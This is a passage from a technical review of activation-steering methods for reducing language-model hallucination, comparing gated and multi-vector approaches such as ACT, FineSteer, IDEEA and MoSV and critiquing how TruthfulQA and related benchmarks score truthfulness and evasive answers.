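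One reason may be that ACT's probes are trained on the last tokens of complete answers but score every token during generation, including those before the answer contains any claim. *Steering When Necessary* applied a probe trained on complete question-answer pairs to TruthfulQA questions without answers. The probe's truthfulness probabilities fell mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. If ACT's probes behave similarly, steering starts at roughly 50–70% of full strength whatever the question. The strength also never reaches zero, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 1.

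MAT-Steer learns its gates together with its vectors. As *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* explains, the main training objective makes steered activations from undesirable answers resemble activations from desirable ones. One penalty reduces how far the gates open on activations that are already desirable. Another keeps most gates nearly closed on undesirable activations, so that only the vectors for relevant attributes have much effect. With the main objective alone, the multiple-choice score was 53.8%. Adding only the first penalty raised it to 55.5%, and adding only the second raised it to 56.7%.

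At inference, MAT-Steer steers only the query's tokens, so its gates can respond to a loaded word in the question but not to a false statement the model has begun to write.

The paper also tests the gates on FaithEval, whose questions come with passages that contradict common knowledge. MAT-Steer scored 56.9% and Inference-Time Intervention 50.7%, and the paper attributes the higher score to the gates finding the misleading tokens. However, its examples are inconsistent about what counts as a correct answer. In one, the model should reject a passage claiming that leaves grow at the top of trees to collect water, but in another it should accept a passage claiming that wood floats because it is magnetic. The result is therefore poor evidence that the gates detect falsehoods.

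DSAS blends the original activation with the steered one, $T(h)$:

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

If $T$ adds a vector $\lambda v$, this becomes $h' = h + g(h)\,\lambda v$, which is the general form with a single vector. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train one logistic classifier per layer on 32 sentences that show the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones. They average the activations over each sentence because they have no labels for which tokens show the behaviour. They then reduce the averages to five principal components, since a classifier with thousands of weights could fit 64 examples by chance.

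The comparison included only settings that raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Within those limits, contrastive activation addition, the single-vector method of Panickssery and colleagues, cut Qwen2.5 7B's toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding the gate cut it to 9.8%. Because the gate mostly leaves harmless text unsteered, a user can increase the overall steering strength without further reducing the model's general performance.

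None of the main experiments concerned hallucination, which is probably harder to gate than toxicity because a false date looks like a true one, while toxic words are visible in the text. The gate is also unhelpful when its classifier can't separate its two training sets, because the output then stays near 0.5 and the method steers everything at half strength.

FASB averages the probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong:

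$$D = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{k=1}^{24}\big(1 - p_k(a_k)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probe at head $k$ and $a_k$ is that head's activation at the newest token. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with steering, at a strength proportional to $D$. It keeps steering for the rest of the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the strength setting is 60. If $D$ reaches 0.55 after the fourteenth token, the model keeps the first four tokens and continues from there at a strength of 33.

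Going back is essential, because without it True\*Info was 62.1%, below the unsteered model's 66.5%. According to the paper, this is because steering comes too late once the model has started a false claim. In a short answer, ten tokens may be nearly everything written so far, so going back that far is close to starting again.

When to steer also affected this score more than how strongly to steer. Steering every answer at constant strength scored 76.1%. Steering at constant strength only after the probes triggered an alarm scored 82.1%, and making the strength proportional to $D$ lowered this to 80.6%. On multiple-choice questions, however, proportional strength raised MC1 from 43.0% to 48.7%.

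Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token in a correct answer had an independent 1% chance of causing one, 39% of correct 50-token answers would trigger steering. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, but long answers would still trigger steering more often than short ones. TruthfulQA answers are mostly short, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how FASB would handle an essay.

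### How earlier steering affects later gates

Like routers, gates trained on an unsteered model face drift when steering at early layers changes their inputs. Wang and colleagues don't measure the size of this drift in the IDEEA paper.

Steering at earlier layers has a partly predictable effect on a later gate. Suppose a late probe in ACT would normally give a truthfulness score of 0.3, which gives a steering weight of 0.7. If steering at earlier layers raises the score to 0.8, the weight falls to 0.2. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues make a similar argument for DSAS, whose later layers steer less when earlier ones have moved the activation away from the unwanted behaviour. This helps if the answer has improved. But steering might raise a later probe's score without changing what the model is about to write, and then steering at the later heads would weaken too soon.

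Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version of the gates with steering active, on the shifted activations. With one type of gate, this version gave a toxicity score of 5.2% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 4.0% for gates trained on the unsteered model. The corresponding scores were 12.9% and 12.8% on Qwen2.5 7B, and 1.6% and 2.3% on Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that the mismatch has little practical effect. This is reassuring, but joint training also changes the steering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. A direct test for ACT would be to measure how accurately its late probes classify true and false answers with the earlier steering on and off.

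Steering at a single layer avoids the problem. The activations entering that layer depend only on the unsteered layers below it, so steering can affect the gate's later inputs only by changing the generated text. FineSteer goes further by computing its gate from the query before any steering.

### A type of question or an actual error

A gate like FineSteer's detects queries that resemble its training questions, but that resemblance doesn't mean the model is about to make a mistake. Weng and colleagues don't describe removing TruthfulQA questions that the model already answers correctly. If the training half resembles the test half, Llama 3 8B needed no correction on close to half of the questions used as examples of "needs correction".

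Such a gate can fail in both directions. Gemma's confusion of the Volvo B58 bus with a BMW engine involves no popular myth, so a gate trained on TruthfulQA might stay closed and leave the error uncorrected. The gate could also open fully for a question about a myth that the model already rejects. These are predictions, since the paper doesn't report gate values separately for questions the model gets right and wrong. That comparison would be easy to make, and if the average gate values were the same, the gate would be detecting only the type of question.

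In *Steering When Necessary*, FASB scored 80.6% on True\*Info when it monitored the answer to decide whether and how strongly to steer, and 72.6% when it decided from the question alone. The question-only version also scored lower than steering everything at constant strength (76.1%), although it did better on multiple-choice questions.

However, the test puts question-based gates at a disadvantage because it reused probes trained on complete answers. Truthfulness probabilities of 0.3 to 0.5 correspond to values of $D$ between 0.5 and 0.7. FASB's thresholds on TruthfulQA were 0.4 to 0.5, so nearly every question would have triggered steering. The result shows that a probe trained on answers is a poor gate for questions, but a question's activation may still help predict an error.

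A fairer way to train the gate would be to run the unsteered model on the training questions, judge its answers, and label only the questions it got wrong as needing correction. *Steering When Necessary* objects that this requires new data for every model. But steering vectors already require new activations for each one, and generating and judging another 408 answers would add little work.

Adaptive steering appears to help less on factual questions from datasets it wasn't trained on. *Steering When Necessary* took the probes and vectors FASB had learned on TruthfulQA and applied them to multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. FASB scored 59.3% and 67.6%, only 2.8 and 1.1 points more than Inference-Time Intervention, which steers at constant strength. On TruthfulQA, it led by 9.4 points on the same measure. ACT also transferred only modestly, raising LLaMA-7B's score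 on Natural Questions from 50.6% to 52.5%. Weng and colleagues tested FineSteer's effect on hallucination only on TruthfulQA, so it is unknown how its gate behaves on ordinary factual questions.

### Using a hallucination detector as the gate

A gate could instead use a probe trained to recognise false answers. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses a steering vector. After the model finishes an answer, they run the text through it again with a learned vector added at a middle layer. The vector is meant to push true and false answers into two well-separated groups at the final layer, and it doesn't change the text of the answer. The detector then scores the answer by how close it lies to the centre of each group.

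Park and colleagues trained their detector on 32 labelled answers from TruthfulQA, plus unlabelled answers that it could classify confidently. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.842, close to the 0.855 of a fully supervised version. It needs a finished answer, so a system can't use it to decide in advance whether to steer. Instead, the system could generate an answer normally, check it, and generate a steered replacement if the detector flags it. This would add a check to every answer and a second generation for those flagged.

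Even a good detector would flag many correct answers when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, and the detector's scores for true and false answers follow normal curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.842, a cutoff that catches 77 of the false answers would also flag about 225 of the 900 true ones, so about three quarters of the answers sent for steering would already be correct.

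Steering also may not correct an error that has been detected. At best, Simhi and colleagues corrected 21% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer and about 7% of those they made because they didn't know it. If all 77 detected errors were of the first kind, steering would fix at most about 16 of them, so it would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about 7% of the 225 correct answers. If all 77 were of the second kind, that threshold would be about 2%.

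Steering all 1,000 answers without a gate would fix at most 21 errors, and spoiling 2.3% of the 900 correct answers would cancel that gain. On these figures, using the detector roughly triples that break-even rate. With a detector that also distinguished ignorance from error, the system could do better by steering only the errors the model can correct and having the model decline to answer the rest.

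## How the reduction in hallucination is measured

A steering method can make a model say fewer false things by leading it to answer correctly or to decline to answer. These outcomes differ greatly in value to a user, and the usual scores treat them differently. Most results for the mixture methods come from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose simplest score gives full marks for declining to answer.

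### The questions in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The benchmark doesn't target other kinds of mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct product is 152,643).

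Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a supporting source. The researchers estimate that people would dispute their evaluations on 2–6% of questions, so very small differences between models may not be meaningful.

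TruthfulQA's questions were chosen for difficulty, so the share a model gets wrong doesn't estimate how often it hallucinates in ordinary use. Changing one to three words often made a question easy. For example, GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. The benchmark also leaves out long texts and extended conversations.

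TruthfulQA probably suits steering better than most factual tests do. Its misconceptions and their corrections are well known, so both probably appear in a model's training data. Simhi and colleagues found that steering fixes errors more often when the model has learned the right answer, and many errors on TruthfulQA should be of that kind. This is an inference, but it would help explain why gains shrink on other datasets.

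Lin and colleagues intended the questions only for testing, and suspected that if a model were shown examples from the benchmark, its score would overstate its truthfulness on real tasks. But steering methods learn from some of these questions, usually about half, so their scores measure how well they handle new questions of a familiar type, written by the same three people.

### Truthful, informative or both

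In the open-ended task, the model writes an answer, and a judge decides whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it makes no false claims. The True score is the percentage of answers judged truthful, and the Info score is the percentage judged informative. In the original human evaluation, judges chose from 13 labels for truth, each with a fixed score from 0 to 1, and the pass mark was 0.5.

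Under this scheme, "I have no comment" scores 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would therefore have a True score of 100%. For example, one question describes a Jewish American businessman from New York and asks for the surname that follows "Bernie". Unsteered Llama 2 Chat answered "Bernie Sanders". With ACT it answered "I have no comment", and this change counts as a complete success in the True score.

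Prompting alone can greatly increase the share of truthful answers. With the standard prompt, 20.4% of GPT-3's answers were truthful. Instructing it to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain raised this to 58.1%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

True\*Info is supposed to prevent evasion from raising the score, but papers calculate it either by multiplying the True and Info percentages or by taking the percentage of answers that pass both tests. Suppose a model evades half the questions and gives informative but false answers to the rest. Its True and Info scores are both 50%, so the product is 25%, although no answer is both truthful and informative. For GPT-3 with the cautious prompt, the product is 36.8%, while 21.4% of answers passed both tests.

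For ACT, Wang and colleagues define True\*Info as the truth rate multiplied by the information rate. Liao and colleagues' figures for QRAE fit that definition (69.5% × 89.2% = 62.0%). The IDEEA paper also describes a product, but its numbers fit the share of answers that are both true and informative. For unsteered Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports a truth rate of 0.886, an information rate of 0.392 and a combined score of 0.279, although the product of the two rates is 0.347. If every false answer was informative, the share of answers that were both true and informative would be 0.886 + 0.392 − 1 = 0.278, which is within 0.001 of the reported score.

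The share passing both tests is the better measure, and the product only narrows it to a range. If $T$ and $I$ are the True and Info scores as proportions and $B$ is the share of answers that pass both tests, then

$$\max(0,\ T + I - 1)\ \le\ B\ \le\ \min(T, I)$$

For LLaMA-7B with ACT, a True score of 58.0% and a True\*Info score of 42.3% imply an Info score of about 73%. The share of its answers that were both truthful and informative could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 58%. The range for the unsteered model is 20% to 24%, so ACT must have raised this share, but by an uncertain amount.

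True\*Info is the product of the True and Info percentages, so it can't be higher than either. In the ACT results, Mean-Centring, the single-vector method with the highest True\*Info score, has a True score of 29.0% and a True\*Info score of 31.6%. At least one of these figures must be wrong. This affects ACT's reported lead over the best rival method, which the paper calculates from this row.

In FineSteer, Weng and colleagues report True scores without Info scores, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from evasive answers.

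Another reported measure uses BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. An answer passes if it is more similar to the closest true reference answer than to the closest false one. This method doesn't need a judge trained on the benchmark, but it may rate a statement and its denial as similar because they can share most of their words. In the original tests, this kind of comparison agreed with human labels on 91% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers, but on only 72% of answers written by a person.

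### The multiple-choice scores

MC1 and MC2 don't need a judge because the model doesn't write anything. Researchers calculate how probable the model finds each listed answer. MC1 depends only on whether the correct option ranks first, while MC2 uses all the true and false reference answers and measures how much of their total probability goes to the true ones:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum P(\text{true answers})}{\sum P(\text{true answers}) + \sum P(\text{false answers})}$$

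Suppose a question has true answers with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 and false answers with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. If the first true answer is the correct option for MC1, the model fails, because 0.04 is larger than 0.03. Its MC2 score is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. If steering raises the first true answer's probability to 0.05 and changes nothing else, the model passes MC1 and its MC2 score rises to 0.5.

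Evasive answers don't improve multiple-choice scores unless they are among the options. However, a model that gives a correct answer a higher probability than a few alternatives might not write that answer itself. Long answers are also at a disadvantage, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A method can improve multiple-choice scores and scores for generated answers by very different amounts. ACT raised LLaMA-7B's True score, which rates generated answers, by 34 points but its multiple-choice MC1 score by only 3.5.

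The answer options also contain clues to the correct answer. For example, the correct option is often the odd one out. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules using only the answer options could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version. Evans, Lin and James Chua then released a binary-choice version, which offers only the best true answer and the best false one. Models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not been relying much on these clues.

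A steering vector might exploit differences in form between true and false answers more, because it learns from the benchmark's own reference answers and can pick up patterns such as a tendency towards denials. The binary version reduces the clues available from comparing several options, but it wouldn't remove these differences. The ACT, FineSteer and IDEEA papers don't report scores on the binary version.

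### Judge models and ACT's human check

Human evaluation is slow, so most open-ended scores come from a judge model. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to judge truthfulness, using about 22,000 labelled answers. It agreed with human labels about 90% of the time or more on most model families it had not seen in training, but only 80% of the time on GPT-3 answers in the style of a blog post. It tended to misclassify qualified or indirect answers, and a similar judge for informativeness was biased towards marking long answers as informative.

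A judge's 90% agreement with the labels is less impressive when nearly all the answers are true. The judge agreed with the labels on 89.5% of a human participant's answers, but 94% of those answers were true, so marking every answer as true would have agreed with the labels more often. Models can now have truth rates close to 94% without steering. In the IDEEA experiments, all six unsteered models had truth rates between 82% and 94%.

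The original judge was also trained on all of TruthfulQA's reference answers, the same source used to train steering vectors. A vector that makes answers sound like the true references could therefore raise the judge's scores without making the answers more accurate. Human evaluation can help detect this.

Wang and colleagues did such a check for ACT, with ten evaluators from medicine, science and engineering, law, education and linguistics. The table compares their ratings with the automatic True score. The last column estimates the share of uninformative answers as 100% minus the Info score, which is True\*Info divided by True.

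| Model | Automatic judge | Human evaluators | Gap in points | Uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24.0% | 23.4% (±3.8) | 0.6 | 4% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat with ACT | 73.3% | 71.1% (±6.1) | 2.2 | 11% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 61.8% | 57.1% (±4.5) | 4.7 | 21% |
| LLaMA with ACT | 58.0% | 47.9% (±5.3) | 10.1 | 27% |

The judge's scores show that ACT improved LLaMA by 34.0 points, while the human ratings show a gain of 24.5. For LLaMA 2 Chat, the human ratings show the larger gain (14.0 points, compared with 11.5), so the judge isn't simply biased towards steered models. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings grows with the share of uninformative answers.

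One explanation is that the evaluators gave less credit for evasion. They were asked whether each answer was factually correct and contained useful information, and "I have no comment" is arguably neither correct nor useful. Four models are too few to establish this, and the paper doesn't explain how the evaluators' two judgements were combined into one percentage. Steered LLaMA's answers may also have sounded more truthful to the judge than they were. Publishing the human ratings for each answer would show which explanation is right.

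### Why scores from different papers can't be compared

OpenAI has retired the original judge, and research groups have replaced it in different ways. For ACT, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's recommended substitute, davinci-002, and warn that this makes their scores differ from those in the Inference-Time Intervention paper. Three other papers all tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and found very different levels of truthfulness before any steering.

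| | FineSteer | QRAE | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model's official template | Set-up from Inference-Time Intervention | Six example questions and answers first |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Not named | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI |
| Data split | 408 training and 409 test questions | Two halves, each tested in turn | Half for development, half for testing |
| True score, unsteered | 45.5% | 69.5% | 89.1% |
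| True score with Inference-Time Intervention | 50.4% | 79.8% | 94.9% |

FineSteer's own result for this model, 62.4%, is lower than the unsteered score in the QRAE paper, but this doesn't show which method is better. Results for Inference-Time Intervention also differ between papers. It raised True\*Info from 62.0% to 69.0% in the QRAE experiments but slightly lowered it, from 68.9% to 68.1%, in the IDEEA experiments.

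Different splits can't explain much of this, because with 409 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error (the typical error from the choice of questions) is about 2.5 points. The judges' treatment of evasion may explain more. The IDEEA judge counts refusals as truthful, while the prompt used by Weng and colleagues has no rule for "I have no comment". They asked GPT-4 whether an answer was closer to the correct or the incorrect examples, and told it to use its own knowledge if the answer matched neither.

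In the IDEEA experiments, about 20% of unsteered Llama 3's answers were truthful but uninformative. Even if GPT-4 had marked all of these as false, that would explain less than half of the 44-point difference from FineSteer's baseline. The rest presumably comes from the prompts and from how the judges assess ordinary answers. The prompt can also affect evasion. The standard TruthfulQA prompt includes a question about the square root of banana with the reply "I have no comment", which a model can repeat instead of answering other questions.

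Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems if the researchers tuned the rival methods fairly. To compare methods from different papers, someone would have to run them all with the same prompt and questions and have the same judge score the answers.

### Tests on ordinary facts

DefAn, an eight-domain benchmark that Rahman and colleagues released in 2024, contains questions with definite answers such as names, dates and numbers. *Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* uses 10,615 of these questions and scores the model's answers by exact match. If the reference answer is 1911, "1912" fails, and so does "It was in 1911" under a strict version of the rule.

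Unlike the True score, exact match counts "I don't know" as wrong, just like an invented date. If steering turned every false answer into "I don't know", it would eliminate hallucination on the benchmark without changing the score. Unsteered accuracy in the MoSV experiments was 19.7%, but the model didn't necessarily hallucinate on the other 80.3% of questions.

DefAn's main advantages are that it is large and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. At an accuracy near 20%, the standard error for 10,615 independent questions is about 0.4 percentage points. The actual error may be larger, because questions in the same domain can be very similar.

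Researchers use TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real queries from Google users) and MMLU (which covers 57 subjects) to test whether vectors learned on TruthfulQA work on other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested ACT by applying the vectors and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to 3,610 Natural Questions queries and to MMLU. An improvement on these benchmarks is evidence that the vectors do more than steer the model away from popular myths.

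These tests mostly measure whether a model prefers the right answer, which is easier than producing it. The ACT experiments on Natural Questions follow the procedure of Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to compare with each correct one. Liao and colleagues likewise used MC1 to measure transfer to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The results depend partly on how plausible the false options are. ACT's gain of 1.9 points on Natural Questions means that the model preferred the correct answer on about 69 more questions.

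MMLU is more useful for checking that steering hasn't damaged a model's general knowledge than for measuring hallucination. The model has to choose one of four options, so it can't invent an answer or decline to give one.

### Newer tests that score abstention separately

Several newer benchmarks distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, sorts answers to short factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. SimpleQA Verified, released by Google researchers in 2025, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention.

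Suppose an unsteered model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. After steering, it answers 55 correctly, answers 15 wrongly, and declines 30. The table compares these results with those of a model that declines every question, assuming that all wrong answers are informative.

| Score | Unsteered | Steered | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| True\*Info, as a product | 60% | 59.5% | 0% |
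| Truthful and informative | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| Exact match | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| SimpleQA Verified's harmonic mean | 60% | 64.7% | 0% |
| One point added or subtracted | +20 | +40 | 0 |

Steering removed 25 false answers and lost 5 correct ones. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and an abstention earns nothing, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer when

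$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks should state such a threshold in their instructions, because a model can't choose sensibly whether to abstain without being given the penalty for an error.

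HalluLens, also from 2025, tests a wider range of behaviour. It includes short factual questions, questions that need longer answers based on Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. Steering for truthfulness could plausibly help with invented things even when the model has no hidden fact to recover, since it only has to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

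None of the papers on the four main mixture methods reports results on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience or HalluLens. Weng and colleagues cite HalluLens but don't test FineSteer on it, and the results in the MoSV abstract are all from DefAn. Newer steering research still uses TruthfulQA. For example, *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses it to study the trade-off between steering and a model's other abilities.

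The code for ACT, FineSteer and IDEEA is public, so testing the mixture methods on the newer benchmarks should be practical. The results might be quite different. Small open models know few of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests, so most of any improvement there would have to come from the models declining to answer.

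## How much hallucination the methods remove

The best evidence for storing several vectors comes from experiments that compare them with a single vector using the same model, questions and judge. The table lists five such comparisons. It gives the share of false answers (100% minus the True score) or, for MoSV, the share of answers that failed exact match. The single-vector baseline is Inference-Time Intervention in the ACT and IDEEA rows, the average difference vector in FineSteer's, and contrastive activation addition in MoSV's.

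| Comparison | Model | Unsteered | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, original ablation at constant strength | LLaMA-7B | 76.0% | 70.7% | 46.0% |
| ACT, tested by Liao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30.5% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| FineSteer | Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 49.1% | 45.7% |
| IDEEA (min-perp) | Average of six models | 12.9% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| MoSV | Not stated | 80.3% | 80.0% | 77.9% |

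In ACT's original ablation, using several vectors removed 39% of the false answers, while using one removed 7%. FineSteer removed 11%, and its single-vector version removed 5%. MoSV removed 3% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.4% for one vector. In the other two comparisons, using several vectors left practically the same share of false answers as using one. The mixtures had higher True\*Info scores in those comparisons only because their answers were more informative.

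Wang and colleagues compare answers from Llama 2 Chat with and without ACT, which corrected some errors but not others. Asked for the biggest and most diverse city in Wales, the model answered London without ACT and Cardiff with it. With ACT, the model also stopped recommending defibrillation for a patient whose heart has flatlined. But it still claimed that the United States spends a significant portion of its federal budget on foreign aid.

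### Variety or a stronger push

ACT's ablation on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, shows the largest advantage from using several vectors. Wang and colleagues trained on half of TruthfulQA, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. In the table below, Info is True\*Info divided by True. The last column estimates the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, assuming every false answer was informative.

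| Setting | True | Info | True\*Info | MC1 | Truthful and informative (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.0% | 96% | 23.1% | 25.3% | 20% |
| One vector, constant strength | 29.3% | 94% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 24% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 31.3% | 95% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 26% |
| Several vectors, constant strength | 54.0% | 75% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 29% |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength | 58.0% | 73% | 42.3% | 28.8% | 31% |

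At constant strength, using several vectors instead of one added 12.8 points to True\*Info but only about 5 points to the estimate in the last column. The assumption behind that estimate is reasonable, because a false answer usually makes a definite claim. MC1, the multiple-choice score, rose by only 0.9 points. It should have risen more if the extra vectors mainly helped the model tell true answers from false ones. Much of the effect seems to be on the model's free-form answers, which can include "I have no comment".

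Even the smaller gain may not come from matching corrections to questions, because ACT adds the vectors of all three clusters. At a head that all three selected, three vectors of length one add up to a push of length

$$\sqrt{3 + 6c}$$

where $c$ is their average cosine similarity. The length is 1.7 if the vectors are at right angles and 2.4 if their similarity is 0.5. If the clusters selected different heads, ACT steers more heads instead. Either way, the total push is larger than one cluster's vectors would give at the same strength.

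KL divergence gives a rough measure of steering strength: how far steering shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. Full ACT had a KL of 0.24, and a single vector of the same type (probe weights) had 0.27. A single difference-of-means vector had a KL of 0.79 but reached only 29.9% on True\*Info. Representation Engineering, another single-vector method, had a KL of 1.27 and scored 25.4%, so shifting the probabilities more is clearly not enough to match ACT.

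This counts against the idea that ACT does better simply by steering harder, but not conclusively. The KL of 0.24 is for ACT with adaptive strength. Wang and colleagues report no KL for several vectors at constant strength, the setting that produced most of the gain. They also follow the procedure of Li and colleagues, who measured the shift on ordinary web text. If ACT's probes rate such text as more truthful than LLaMA's answers to trick questions, ACT steers harder on TruthfulQA than 0.24 suggests. The control with random vectors doesn't rule out stronger steering as the explanation, because its KL was only 0.03.

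The tuning is better evidence for variety, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings of each single-vector method separately. If a stronger push along one direction could reach 40%, a wide enough search should have found it. The extra heads could still explain the gain. A good control would split the training questions into three random groups, train probes on each group, and apply them exactly as ACT does. If the random groups also scored about 40%, the gain would not come from the clusters.

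With 40 training questions, ACT reached 39.1% on True\*Info. A prompt containing about 40 example questions and answers, without steering, reached 39.5% and raised MC1 by 10.3 points, compared with 1.9 for ACT. Adding ACT to this prompt raised the True\*Info score to 46.6%, whereas adding Inference-Time Intervention left it at 39.4%.

### FineSteer against one vector and against TruthFlow

To test FineSteer's query-specific vectors, Weng and colleagues kept the gate but replaced these vectors with one global vector. On Qwen2.5 7B, the share of truthful answers was 48.4% without steering, 50.9% with the global vector and 54.3% with the full method. On the 409 test questions, that is 198, 208 and 222 truthful answers, so the query-specific vectors produced 14 more than the global one.

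The paper doesn't report how often the two versions disagreed, so it's unclear whether a 14-question margin is convincing. If they disagreed on only 14 questions, FineSteer was right on all of them, which is very unlikely to be luck. If they disagreed on 100, FineSteer was right on 57 and the global vector on 43, a split that could easily be luck.

The ablation used Qwen, the model on which FineSteer helped least. FineSteer gained 5.9 points there, compared with 13.7 on Llama 3.2 3B, 16.9 on Llama 3 8B and 12.0 on Gemma 2 9B, so the ablation may understate the value of query-specific vectors. On Llama 3 8B, FineSteer raised the share of truthful answers from 45.5% to 62.4%, while AlphaSteer, which learns when to steer but applies nearly the same vector each time, reached 51.8%. This 10.6-point lead is much larger than the one in the ablation, but the two methods differ in more than the number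 of vectors, and FineSteer's learned residual may account for part of it.

The results are also in doubt because Weng and colleagues selected the steering strength from five values but describe only a training set and a test set, with no separate set for tuning. This matters most for Qwen, whose scores were stable only at strengths between 2.0 and 3.0.

TruthFlow, which generates a vector for each query, reached 54.8% on Llama 3 8B in the FineSteer experiments, 7.6 points behind FineSteer. Wang and colleagues reported better results in the paper that introduced TruthFlow, where it raised the same model's score from 52.3% to 64.8% and Gemma 2 9B's from 64.3% to 76.5%. Both papers used 408 of the questions for training and the other 409 for testing, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the 7-point difference between their unsteered Llama scores is surprising.

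Comparing gains is fairer than comparing scores:

- On Llama 3 8B, FineSteer gained 16.9 points. TruthFlow gained 12.5 in its own paper and 9.3 in the FineSteer experiments.
- On Gemma 2 9B, FineSteer gained 12.0 points. TruthFlow gained 12.2 in its own paper and 7.1 in the FineSteer experiments.

FineSteer's advantage on Llama survives this comparison, but its advantage on Gemma depends on the weaker rerun of TruthFlow.

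### What random routing shows

*Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* has by far the largest test set. On 10,615 DefAn questions, MoSV raised exact-match accuracy from 19.7% to 22.1%, or about 255 more correct answers. Using a single vector added 0.3 points, or about 32 answers. If the questions are independent, the 2.1-point difference between the two methods is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement is still small compared with the 80% of answers that were wrong to begin with.

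When a random choice replaced the learned router, accuracy fell to 17.4%. A rough calculation shows how much a wrong choice costs. Suppose that each question has one suitable vector out of eight, that the learned router always finds it, and that it raises accuracy by 2.4 points. A random router finds it one time in eight, so if any other vector changes accuracy by $w$ points,

$$\tfrac{1}{8}(2.4) + \tfrac{7}{8}\,w = -2.3, \qquad w \approx -3.0$$

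On these assumptions, the wrong vector does more harm than the right one does good, and a router has to choose correctly more than 55% of the time to beat no steering. A real router makes some mistakes, so the harm and the benefit are probably both larger than estimated here. The router could easily fall below the break-even rate on a subject it hasn't seen in training.

The result doesn't show that the vectors correct different kinds of error, since vectors that only fit the expected form of answer would also do harm when applied to the wrong questions. The abstract gives no result for the plain average of the eight vectors, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires a router.

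### Fewer refusals with the same number of false answers

Wang and colleagues report that the min-perp version of IDEEA raised the combined truth and information score by an average of 34.2% over six models, compared with 16.2% for Inference-Time Intervention. These are relative gains, so models with low starting scores have a large influence on the average. Gemma 2 2B's score started at 27.9% and roughly doubled. Without that model, the average gains fall to 20% for IDEEA and 6% for Inference-Time Intervention.

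The scores below come from half of the questions in TruthfulQA. The researchers split these questions into five equal parts and scored each part using the settings that worked best on the other four.

| Model | Unsteered | Inference-Time Intervention | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7% | 50.9% | 87.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 75.2% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
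| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9% | 46.3% | 27.1% | 57.2% |

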